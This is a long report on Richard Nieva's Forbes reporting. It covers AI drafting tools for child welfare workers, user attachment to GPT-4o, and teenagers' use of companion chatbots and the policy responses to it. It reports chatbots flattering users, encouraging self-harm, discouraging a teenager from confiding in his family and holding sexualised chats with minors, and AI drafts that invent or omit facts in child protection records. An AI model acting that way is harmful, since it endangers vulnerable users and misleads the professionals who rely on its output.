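# Richard Nieva's Forbes reporting on child safety and generative AI harms

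## Richard Nieva's work at Forbes and how much of it concerns children

Richard Nieva is a senior writer at Forbes who covers artificial intelligence, mostly the companies that build it and their investors and executives. His stories seldom involve children. Of the 41 items in two lists of his work from late 2024 to April 2026, only an August 2025 story about AI tools for social workers touches on them.

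Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, has raised two big worries about children. Offenders can use it to make sexual abuse imagery, and minors can grow attached to chatbots that act as friends or partners. Neither list contains a Nieva story on either subject. Both lists have large gaps, so they show what he usually writes about but don't rule out stories on other subjects.

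### From Fortune to Forbes

Nieva started out as a general technology reporter. His Fortune author page, *Richard Nieva*, lists articles from at least December 2011 to September 2013. He covered cloud storage, Silicon Valley share offerings and, in September 2013, the history of the file-sharing service Napster. One article from July 2012, "A better after-school special", may involve young people, judging by its headline, but it appeared a decade before ChatGPT.

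He later joined CNET, a technology news site. Worth's *Richard Nieva*, a short biography from those years, describes him as a senior reporter in San Francisco who covered "everything from Google and Facebook to smartphone theft."

Nieva next worked at BuzzFeed News, where he shared the byline on an April 2022 investigation of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In exchange for eye scans by a silver sphere called the Orb, Worldcoin's agents offered people a voucher for $20 of a currency that did not yet exist. BuzzFeed News drew on confidential presentations, contracts, more than 100 screenshots of internal discussions and interviews with eight current and former Orb operators. The company had stored almost half a million iris scans and would not say when it would delete them. Users, especially in Africa and Asia, had sent the operators hundreds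 of angry messages demanding their money. Kenya's data commissioner said her office "was not aware" that Worldcoin was sending Kenyans' biometric data abroad.

Children appear only briefly in that story, when some parents brought theirs to a sign-up event in rural Indonesia. But the investigation shows that Nieva has reported on harm to ordinary people, using leaked documents and the accounts of those involved, as well as interviewing executives.

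Nieva was at Forbes by August 2022. He wrote about Altman again in February 2026, in a cover profile with his colleague Anna Tong.

### What would count as a story on children and AI

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means images, video or other content showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is such material made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, receives reports of suspected CSAM from technology companies and the public through the CyberTipline, which it set up in 1998, and passes them to police. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC's policy glossary, which points to the federal statute, defines CSAM a bit more narrowly than everyday usage does, as visual depictions of sexually explicit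 conduct involving a child.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, of which 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI. But Amazon's AI services filed more than 1.1 million of those after detecting possible CSAM in data for training AI, and its reports contained nothing police could use to find an offender or a victim. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 other reports in which offenders possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to. A journalist who quotes only the 1.5 million figure will give readers a greatly exaggerated idea of how much offenders use these tools.

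NCMEC also tracks cases in which people use "nudify" apps to make deepfake nudes of real people, often their own classmates. A story about a school where this happened would clearly belong in the count.

Companion chatbots are harder to define. The term means a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, so it includes many products that aren't sold as companions. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved that October, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet "a user's social needs" with human-like responses, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots that do only customer service. A Virginia commission went further in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), where it saw no meaningful difference, for policy purposes, between products marketed as "AI companions" and general chatbots,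 such as ChatGPT, that people use for company.

Nieva has written a story about people attached to ChatGPT, which on the Virginia view counts as coverage of companion chatbots. His profile of Sierra, a startup that sells customer service agents to businesses, would not count under California's exemption.

### One story in 41

The more recent of the two lists consists of 20 posts from the social network Bluesky, where Nieva announces his stories, dated from August 21, 2025 to April 23, 2026 (Nieva, 2026). The older list, Prowly's *Richard Nieva*, comes from a media database that sells journalists' contact details. Its 21 Forbes items are undated, but the events in them suggest a period from about late 2024 to early 2025. No item appears in both lists.

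| Subject | Nieva's posts | Prowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies: leaders, money, products, deals | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Forbes rankings and newsletters | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Government action on technology and visas | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Effects of AI on other businesses and on workers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| People who turn to chatbots for company or support | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Social work involving children | 1 | 0 | 1 |

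Some of these stories could be categorized differently. For example, the one on what President Trump's $100,000 visa fee might do for European startups fits just as well under companies as under government. But only one story is about children, however they are categorized.

The company stories are conventional business journalism, and many include a valuation or a fortune. Nieva reported that the coding company Replit had raised $400 million at a $9 billion valuation, and that the founders of Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, had become the world's youngest self-made billionaires at 22. He interviewed the head of Amazon's cloud business about drone strikes on data centers in the Middle East. For his profile of Sierra, he talked to Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, the former bosses of the company's two founders. The older list also includes stories on OpenAI's corporate struggles,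 the Chinese company DeepSeek and the US Justice Department's case against Google.

The one story that touches on children is dated August 20, 2025, and Nieva named no co-author when he posted it. It covers a partnership between Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and Binti, a startup whose software child welfare agencies use, to help social workers with paperwork. The subject is related to child safety but has little to do with abuse imagery or companion chatbots.

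Two other stories are about emotional reliance on chatbots, which is also central to the worry about teenagers, but neither is about children. On October 18, 2025, Nieva and Rashi Shrivastava reported on elderly people who talk to AI bots to ease loneliness. On December 19, Nieva wrote about ChatGPT users who objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm style, with the cooler GPT-5. His post on that story mentions people with autism, ADHD and special needs, but not minors.

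None of the titles in the older list concerns children. Two of the entries are issues of The Prompt, Forbes's AI newsletter, with headlines about a possible "AI czar" and a "Manhattan Project for AI". Newsletters tend to cover several stories, so either issue could include a brief item on child safety that its headline doesn't mention, but that would hardly change the overall picture of his beat.

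### The missing three years

By December 2026 Nieva had been at Forbes for more than four years, and the two lists cover roughly one of those years. Neither list includes anything from before late 2024, so his first two years or so are missing. There is another gap of several months in the spring and summer of 2025, and neither list includes anything after April 23, 2026.

NCMEC began tracking generative AI in CyberTipline reports in 2023, in the middle of the first gap, which gave reporters covering AI an obvious opportunity to write about it. The last gap is the most serious because it covers more than seven months of Nieva's latest work. The only trace of that work is a startup ranking that Forbes published in July 2026, which Nieva had said in March he was taking over. No story by him on AI-generated CSAM, or on minors and companion chatbots, has turned up for any of these periods, but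 with so little material to search, that is weak evidence that none exists.

The lists are incomplete even for the months they cover. Nieva chooses what to post, and 20 posts in eight months is a modest number for a full-time reporter. None appeared between December 21, 2025 and February 3, 2026. But reporters like to promote their big investigations, and it would be odd for him to post about Google's food waste and leave out a major story on child abuse imagery. The absence of such a story is therefore some evidence that he didn't publish one in those eight months, though he could much more easily have left out a short news item.

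Prowly's list cuts off long headlines, leaves out co-authors and gives "Electrical" as one of his three topics, which suggests that nobody checked the entry closely.

Of the 41 listed stories, one concerns children. If the 41 were a random sample of everything Nieva has written for Forbes, that result would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. They aren't random, so the real uncertainty is wider. It seems safe to say that few of his stories from the period the lists cover concern children, and this is likely true of his Forbes work as a whole. Saying that no others do would be a guess. Forbes's own archive of his stories would be the best place to check.

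### Whose story is it?

Several other Forbes reporters cover child safety, and some of them have written about AI and abuse imagery. A reader who knows that Nieva covers AI for Forbes could easily credit him with a colleague's story on AI and children.

Nieva named colleagues as co-authors in five of his 20 posts. Anna Tong co-wrote the Altman profile and a separate article drawn from the same interviews. Rashi Shrivastava co-wrote the stories on visas and lonely seniors, and she and Iain Martin worked with him on a scoop about Lovable, a Swedish coding startup.

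A Forbes story's web address names only one writer, so it doesn't show whether anyone else worked on the story. The address of the Lovable story names Martin and that of the story on seniors names Shrivastava, so a search for addresses containing "richardnieva" would miss both. The same search would find the two Altman pieces and the visa story, but it wouldn't show that Nieva had co-writers on them.

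Summaries on other sites often omit the author. *Next Billion-Dollar Startups 2026* (2026), a page on the news aggregator Ground News, credits the July 2026 startup ranking to "Forbes" and names no journalist. Nieva probably had a large part in the ranking, given what he had said in March, but readers can't confirm that from the summary. If a summary like this covered a child safety story, which any of several Forbes journalists might have written, readers couldn't tell from it who had done the work.

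It is sensible to credit a story to Nieva only if its byline names him or he has presented it as his own, and to name any co-authors. The phrase "Forbes reports" in someone else's article isn't enough. Prowly's 21 titles are decent evidence of his beat, since a few wrong entries would hardly change the pattern, but they are poor evidence that he wrote any particular story.

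## Anthropic's AI for social workers: the Binti story

In his post on the August 2025 story, Nieva described Anthropic's partnership with Binti as the AI company's "first foray into government social work" and noted that Binti is backed by the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Agencies use Binti's software to approve foster parents and manage cases, and the new AI tools would draft parts of the paperwork. These details come from Nieva's post and the two companies' statements, not from the Forbes story itself, so they don't show whom he quoted or which risks he raised.

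Binti (2025) issued its press release on August 21, a day after the date in the web address of Nieva's story, so he probably had the news in advance. The company was opening its AI tools, which run on Claude, to all child welfare agencies after a pilot with 20 of them. The release quotes Binti's chief executive, Felicia Curcuru, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, who praised Binti for "cutting through months of paperwork". It does not name any of the 20 agencies. Binti's *AI in Government Social Services*, a later article for agencies, names San Bernardino County, California, as a user.

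According to Nieva's headline, Anthropic was letting social workers from hundreds of government agencies use its AI. The count is right for agencies that could sign up, since Binti had more than 550 client agencies in 36 states and the District of Columbia. But when Binti (2025) released some of these tools in May, each agency had to request them before its workers could use them. It is unclear how many have done so.

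### How far Binti reaches into child protection

Binti says its customers handle 46% of child welfare in the United States. Anthropic's *Binti modernizes child welfare systems with Claude*, a customer story on Claude's website, puts the figure at 47% of children in care. Both numbers measure the reach of all Binti's software, not of its AI alone.

Binti's software covers much more than foster care applications. *New*, a page promoting the company's latest module, lists tools for intake (when an agency first hears of a possible problem), investigations, placements and payments. An agency could use Binti for a child's whole case, from the first report to the foster home.

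The AI drafting tool, now called Binti Scribe, has a narrower scope. A worker starts by searching for a caregiver, and Binti says the search currently finds only primary caregivers. The AI's drafts are therefore mostly about adults who want to look after a child. Children are involved later, when the agency decides where to place them.

### One case file

Suppose a caseworker visits a couple who have applied to foster. She is preparing a home study, the report an agency uses to decide whether a household is fit to take a child. With the couple's permission, she records the conversation in Binti or with her phone's voice memo app. She selects their file and asks for a case note, answers to a form's questions, or both.

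The software transcribes the recording and writes its drafts from the transcript. The case note is divided into sections with headings. On the form, an icon marks the answers that the AI suggested. Binti tells the caseworker to either edit each of these answers or tick a box confirming that the AI transcribed it correctly. She can also open the word-for-word transcript to compare. The case note has just one button, which marks the whole draft as reviewed. Presumably she can click it even if she has only skimmed the draft.

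Binti's instructions make the caseworker responsible for checking the report. Her agency may also have a supervisor read the finished version, but the supervisor wasn't in the couple's living room and can't tell what is missing.

Months later, a colleague might ask Binti's chat tool about the couple. The tool answers from case notes, completed forms and basic data about the applicants. It can't read uploaded documents, according to Binti. If the case note contains a mistake and a scanned letter in the same file contradicts it, the tool will draw on the mistake and miss the letter.

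### How a mistake could reach a child

Suppose the couple mention that an adult son with a history of violence stays with them most weekends, and the draft leaves him out. If the caseworker doesn't notice, the home study will describe a safer household than the real one. The agency then approves the couple and adds their home to the list that workers search when a child needs somewhere to live. Workers can filter that list by capacity, availability and location, according to *Binti Solutions for the Public Sector*, a product page from the reseller Carahsoft. A worker looking for a bed late at night may choose a home from the list without reading its home study.

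An invented or misplaced detail can do harm too. If the draft attributes a brother's drinking problem to the husband, the agency may turn down a good home, and a child may wait longer for one. Mixing up family members was a weakness of Binti's AI. Until October 2025, it had no information on who lived in a household beyond what people said in the recording, according to Binti's product update *Winter Wins* (2026).

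Background checks, references and the caseworker's memory would probably stop most such errors. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because a reader is more likely to notice a strange sentence than a missing one. They are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six AI note-takers for family doctors, found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six.

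No report of a Binti draft harming a child has turned up, but an AI error has already reached a children's court in Australia. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator in the state of Victoria, describes the case. A child protection worker in Victoria had used ChatGPT to draft a report on a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offenses. The text played down the risks to the child. Futurism reported that it favorably described a doll that the father had allegedly used for sexual purposes.

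iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* quotes a statement from the regulator, OVIC, that the error did not change the outcome of the case. OVIC still ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for its child protection workers. Unlike the Australian worker, Binti's customers have a contract and a review screen, but in both situations a busy professional approves a fluent draft.

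### Drafting is not scoring

Binti calls its tools "administrative AI" and contrasts them with "predictive AI", which produces risk scores, forecasts outcomes or recommends what to do about a case. A predictive tool might rate a family 17 out of 20 for risk, and the worker would have to decide how far to trust the number. Binti's tools don't rate families, but their drafts still influence the decision through the facts that the worker reads in them.

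Indiana is trying a more predictive approach. Its federal pilot, worth $600,000 over three years, is meant to produce an algorithm for matching foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

Binti argues that administrative tools need lighter oversight than predictive ones. It has an interest in saying this because it sells administrative tools, but the distinction is reasonable for a tool that only transcribes. It is less convincing for the chat tool, which has to pick out what matters in a long file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, tested language models on a similar job. The models could trace broad themes through a family's case notes but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the goals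 set for the family, and they did worse as cases grew more complex. The study didn't test Binti's product, but a worker who relies on the chat tool instead of reading the file risks the same kind of failure.

### Does it save time?

The companies' main claim is that a home visit report now takes under two hours instead of three or four. Anthropic adds that some workers save as much as 75%. Neither company says how many workers these figures are based on or how it measured the time. Under the heading "Saving 50% Social Worker Time", Binti quotes a San Bernardino social worker who gives an almost identical estimate. The heading greatly overstates the saving, because writing these reports is only part of a social worker's job.

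Anthropic also advertises a cut in the time it takes to license a family, from 110 days to under 90, or about 18%. Further down the same page, it lists an 18% cut among the results of Binti's software in general, before describing what Claude has added, so the improvement may have nothing to do with Claude.

No independent evaluation of Binti's AI has turned up, so the best evidence comes from research on similar tools in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published this research in February 2026. Its researchers worked with 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization. They conducted 39 interviews, most with social workers who used the tools and the rest with managers and technical experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, discussed the results in a webinar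 held by CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, which published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

Most of the social workers said the tools saved them time. Some had cut their time on documents by half, and a few said they were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others saved two or three minutes at a time. Much depended on how carefully they checked the drafts, and those who saved the most time may have been the ones who checked the least. Some workers went through each draft line by line and saved no time, while others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the official system.

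One AI draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker caught it before it went on file. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or described the weather and a family's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were fighting. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific". Interviewees were confident that they had caught the errors in their own drafts, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records.

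The 39 interviews can show that these errors happen but not how often. The workers used products other than Binti, such as Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot, and the models behind such tools have improved since 2025. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, noted in *Scribe and prejudice?* that councils had no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. An agency choosing between Binti and a rival would also lack this information.

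The more impressive numbers come from organizations with a stake in the result. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) cites a pilot in Swindon, England, where the time to write up an adult care assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, reported savings of up to nine hours a week in its own adult services pilot. About 300 of the 1,100 staff it trained use the tool regularly. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reported that even an evaluation paid for by the maker of Magic Notes found that practitioners had to make corrections, which were sometimes lengthy.

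How people feel about a tool can also differ from how much time it saves. *Effects of Introducing Generative AI in Rehabilitation Clinical Documentation*, a study outside social work, timed staff writing their records. The averages for its two periods were 305 and 336 seconds, not a significant difference, partly because correcting the AI's summaries took time. Yet staff felt less time pressure when they used the tool. Most of the evidence on time savings in social work is self-reported, so the true saving could be smaller. AI drafting seems likely to save many social workers some time, but a careful worker probably shouldn't expect it to halve the time she spends writing reports.

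### Privacy, review and later changes

Binti says that it complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that its AI models don't store agencies' data or train on it. Curcuru said Anthropic's refusal to train on customers' data was one reason she chose Claude. But once a recording of a family is uploaded, the audio stays in Binti. Workers can delete the transcribed text but not the recording itself. Families should know this before they agree to be recorded.

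Both companies rely on human review to catch errors. Binti promises that its AI "never makes decisions or recommendations" and that a person approves every draft. Curcuru said the AI never judges whether a family is suitable. The public seems to care about this safeguard. In the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a care assessment. They thought much less of the process when the description didn't mention anyone checking the AI's summary.

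The promise also puts the burden on the caseworker, because Binti holds her responsible for the accuracy of what she accepts. In Britain, *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the social workers' professional association BASW, relays the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that staff could face "professional or legal repercussions" for such errors. If managers use the time saved to hand out more cases, as Dumfries and Galloway's social work chief said some areas have done, workers will have less time to check for errors.

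Binti has made some changes that should help. In October 2025 it began labeling speakers in transcripts and telling the AI who lives in the household. That winter it added a "Fill with AI" button to home studies, which makes the AI easier to use on the forms where errors matter most. It also let agencies block the AI from answering particular questions on selected forms, so caseworkers have to answer the sensitive ones themselves. This is probably the most valuable change for children, provided agencies use it.

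Government rules have mostly moved toward more AI. A US executive order of November 2025 directed the federal health department to expand states' use of AI and predictive analytics in child welfare. Binti advised agencies to keep the protections they had built under earlier federal policy, such as notice to families and appeal rights. In England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on November 20, is the first official guidance to cover both children's and adult services, but it is non-statutory. Stearns County, Minnesota, has a stricter practice than most. It uses AI to draft outlines for child safety plans but enters no sensitive case data. None of these changes is visibly connected to Nieva's story.

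## Attachment to chatbots: the GPT-4o stories and the concern about minors

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o as soon as their accounts received the new model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that there was "no deprecation period at all". Chats begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Some users complained about the new model's writing. Others grieved for GPT-4o as a friend and confidant, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. The next day, Sam Altman told Reddit users that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get the old model back. By August 12, all paying users could use it, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

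No August story by Nieva about this episode has turned up, but his Bluesky posts don't begin until two weeks after the launch. The GPT-4o story he posted is from December 19, four months after paying users got the model back.

### What the users missed

In December, people were still protesting about GPT-4o even though they could pay to use it. Part of the reason was routing, in which ChatGPT chooses the model that answers a message. Among people who had used GPT-4o and then left ChatGPT, 97% gave routing as a reason and 92% blamed restrictive safety limits, according to the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*. The survey went out on December 4, about two weeks before Nieva's story. He didn't mention it in his post, but it makes much the same case as the users he described.

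Of the autistic respondents who still used GPT-4o, 90% called it a "cognitive bridge". They said its stable, predictable patterns helped them process information, regulate themselves and handle interactions. Respondents with a disability or other condition also reported a larger average improvement in their lives than other respondents (4.14 points compared with 3.10), a moderate difference given how widely the answers varied.

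The survey reached people through the #keep4o hashtag on X and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Autistic users who moved to GPT-5 without much trouble had little reason to visit either. The answers show that some people relied heavily on GPT-4o and how they relied on it, but not what share of autistic users the change hurt.

People get attached to chatbots because they readily treat software as a social partner when it has a steady personality and makes small talk. ChatGPT can also refer back to earlier conversations, so its replies to a long-time user seem to come from someone who knows them. A new model with a different manner can then feel like a stranger, even if it is better at most tasks.

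### Why OpenAI made it cooler

Nieva wrote that OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to be "less warm and agreeable" than its predecessor. Agreeableness is a problem when the user is wrong or in danger. One public example involved 16-year-old Adam Raine. In September 2025 his father, Matthew, told a Senate hearing that Adam had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Adam first used it for homework. His father said it became Adam's closest companion and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were.

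Adam was using GPT-4o ("GPT 4.0" in the transcript). His father asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or to pull that model from the market immediately, while the users Nieva wrote about wanted to keep the model's way of talking. Adam's father didn't think age was the whole problem, and he told the senators that he wouldn't want a 20-year-old to be talked to that way either. A compromise that gave adults a warm chatbot and minors a cooler one might therefore not satisfy him.

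OpenAI eventually scheduled GPT-4o's shutdown for February 13, 2026, the day before Valentine's Day. It pointed users to GPT-5.2, which it said had improved in personality and customization. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* reported that people believed the replacement was also meant to set firmer boundaries with users who showed signs of unhealthy dependence. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own copies before the shutdown. No reply from OpenAI to the specific complaint about autistic users has been found.

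### Nieva's interviewees and the question of age

Nieva's October 2025 story with Rashi Shrivastava describes a milder kind of reliance. They interviewed elderly people who talked to AI bots in nursing homes and at home. One said the calls were "not about anything that's really important" but gave them something to do. This person sounds less attached to the bot than the users who mourned GPT-4o, and seems to have used it for casual company.

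The people in that story were plainly adults. Nieva's post about the December story gives no ages, and autism and ADHD affect people of every age, so the users could have included a teenager, though he would probably have said so if the story were about teenagers. If all the users were adults, the two stories help explain how people become attached to a chatbot and why losing it can hurt, but they are not evidence about minors, who may form such attachments more or less easily and may be harmed in different ways.

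Nieva had a good opportunity to ask about children when he and Anna Tong interviewed Altman for their February 2026 profile. They published some of the leftover material on February 4, nine days before the planned GPT-4o shutdown. In a post, Nieva listed Elon Musk, Trump, robotics and vaccines among the topics, and the article's web address adds "fatherhood", so Altman presumably talked about being a parent. Neither the post nor the address shows whether he discussed other people's children using ChatGPT, so they aren't enough to count the interview as coverage of child safety.

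### How many teenagers use companions

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. GovTech reported that 72% had used an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 21% used one a few times a week. A third used companions for social interaction and relationships, which included practicing conversation and seeking mental health support as well as flirting.

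The 72% figure counts teenagers who had used a companion at least once. Senator Josh Hawley overstated it in September 2025 when he wrote to technology companies that "more than seventy percent of American children are now using AI chatbots". His version extends the figure from teenagers to children in general and treats any past use as current use. The 52% figure is a better measure of habit, though someone who opens an app three times a month isn't necessarily attached to it.

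Newer research gives some idea of how inaccurate the phrase "American children" is. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites work by Anne Maheux and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in February 2026, which found that 20% of preteens and 9% of children aged 8 and 9 used AI chatbots. Those figures cover chatbots in general, so the share of young children who use AI companions is probably lower.

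The complaint also cites a Florida Atlantic University study of teenagers who use chatbots, reported in May 2026. About 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured, 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behavior or self-harm, and 13% said they had been exposed to suicidal messages. These numbers are more worrying than the usage figures because they concern harm, but they depend on what teenagers remember and how they understood words like "pressured".

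The evidence on dependence is more limited. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts by teenagers about their own overuse of companion chatbots and found all six components of behavioral addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. People who post about overuse already think they have a problem, so the study describes what dependence looks like but doesn't show how common it is. The complaint cites this study alongside a four-week MIT study in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

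Researchers have also tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate hearing that when its test accounts made obvious references to suicide, only about one in five conversations with Meta AI led to appropriate help. He said Washington Post journalists had independently verified many of the group's findings. Such tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but they don't show how many real teenagers have had such conversations.

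### What prompted lawmakers and companies to act

Three of the main official responses came before either of Nieva's chatbot stories, so those stories can't have prompted them. Senators questioned the makers of companion apps in April 2025 and Meta in August, then held a hearing in September. Nieva's story on elderly users appeared on October 18.

Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch sent the April letters to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai and Replika, asking about safety measures, training data and the staff responsible for safety. In the letter to Chai, which the Office of Senator Padilla (2025) published, the senators cited "recent reports of self-harm" and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, but named no news outlet. The press release, *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), adds that the boy lived in Florida and had talked extensively with a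 Character.AI chatbot, and that lawsuits had followed.

He was Sewell Setzer III, whose mother, Megan Garcia, had sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in the fall of 2024. Much of what followed involved her case. She also joined state senator Steve Padilla in promoting California's companion chatbot law.

The August response to Meta has the clearest link to journalism. On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley (2025) opened an investigation the next day. He cited "reports" without naming Reuters, noted that Meta had confirmed them, and demanded every draft of the rules and the names of those who approved them. Four days later, ten senators from both parties sent Meta a letter with 11 questions, including whether it would commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships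 with children. The footnotes in the copy from the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) name Horwitz and two of his stories. They also cite the Financial Times, Wired and Common Sense Media, but not Forbes.

That is a very direct link between a reporter and a policy response, with a named story, a dated letter and questions drawn from the story's findings. Nothing comparable connects Nieva to any of these actions.

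At the September 16 hearing, three parents who had sued gave the main evidence. Garcia and Raine described their sons' deaths. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him against his family. Senators and witnesses also referred to the leaked Meta rules, but nobody mentioned Forbes or Nieva. Senator Marsha Blackburn said that she and Senator Richard Blumenthal had written to Meta that April after a Wall Street Journal investigation.

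Two days later Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. In his announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he gave the parents' testimony as the main reason and again mentioned reports about Meta. Schiff and Padilla (2025) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbot risks, and their footnotes included stories from Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

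### Character.AI shuts out teenagers

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would stop users under 18, about 10% of its 20 million users, from having open-ended chats with its characters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had seen "recent news reports raising questions" and had heard from regulators. The company didn't identify the reports. They could include Forbes stories, but the only chatbot story by Nieva found from before that date is about the elderly.

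The company was also under other pressure. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, tied the decision to several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the decision.

The restriction took effect on November 25. Teenagers can still use the platform to make videos, stories and streams with its characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The restriction ends the kind of long private conversations described in the lawsuits, but only for users the company correctly identifies as under 18.

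### The states go to court

After asking questions, state governments began suing in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally as a defendant.

Florida's case covers more than child safety. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive marketing and of creating a public nuisance, and its examples include shootings and bad medical advice. On minors, it relies heavily on the Raine family's lawsuit and Common Sense Media's survey. It also draws on reporting by The New Yorker, The Washington Post and The New York Times, among others. The first 40 pages of its filing cite many sources, but not Forbes.

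The state objects to the same warmth that the users in Nieva's reporting missed. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate empathy to keep them talking, and that this is especially dangerous for adolescents. It also says the free version has no age check and that parents can get alerts only if they and their child choose to link accounts.

Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age and a more protective mode for anyone whose age is uncertain. Both sides could be partly right, since estimating someone's age is different from verifying it. How well the system protects teenagers depends on how often it mistakes them for adults, and OpenAI gave no error rate in its statement. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed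 the company over user safety as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

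## AI-generated sexual abuse imagery: what Forbes reported and who wrote it

Alexandra S. Levine, not Richard Nieva, wrote Forbes' *AI Is Creating An Influx Of Child Sex Abuse Images, Data Shows*, an April 2024 story about AI-generated child sexual abuse material reaching the CyberTipline. Levine joined Forbes in 2022 and covered social media, children's online safety and AI. Readers who vaguely remember a Forbes reporter on this subject are probably thinking of her. No story by Nieva about abuse imagery has turned up.

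### Seven stories, two known authors

At least seven Forbes stories published from December 2023 to April 2025 covered AI-made sexual images of minors or the system for reporting abuse.

| Subject | Date | Author | Evidence of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data | December 2023 | Levine | Web address and request for tips |
| Deepfake nudes at a New Jersey high school | March 2024 | Not found | None |
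| Senators' plans for the CyberTipline | By April 2024 | Not found | None |
| AI-related reports to the CyberTipline | April 2024 | Levine | Her author page |
| AI-generated children on TikTok and Instagram | Mid-2024 | Levine | Her author page |
| Thorn's survey on deepfake nudes | March 2025 | Not found | None |
| AI-made abuse imagery | April 2025 | Thomas Brewster | Web address |

The evidence for Levine's authorship is good. A mid-2024 copy of her Forbes author page lists two of the stories, and the one on Stable Diffusion asks readers with tips about child safety to contact her. The evidence for Brewster is thinner. Ingram's *When the Platform Becomes the Predator* links to a Forbes URL that contains Brewster's name. Any of these stories could also have a co-author whom the URL doesn't name.

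The survey story, Forbes' *A Staggering Number Of Teens Personally Know Someone Targeted By Deepfake Nudes* (2025), is available only as a summary on another site, with no byline. Levine is unlikely to have written it, because a January 2025 copy of her author page, Forbes' *Alexandra S. Levine*, already listed her as former staff. Nieva was at Forbes at the time, so he could have written it, but there is no evidence that he did. The same is true of the story about the senators, which appears only as a headline in the links below Levine's April 2024 article.

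### What Levine reported

Levine's first story in the table, Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), covered research by the Stanford Internet Observatory on LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images with those of abuse images that child protection groups had already identified. They found hundreds of known abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Levine reported more than 3,000 suspected ones, and the researchers thought the true number was much higher because they had checked only a small part of the dataset.

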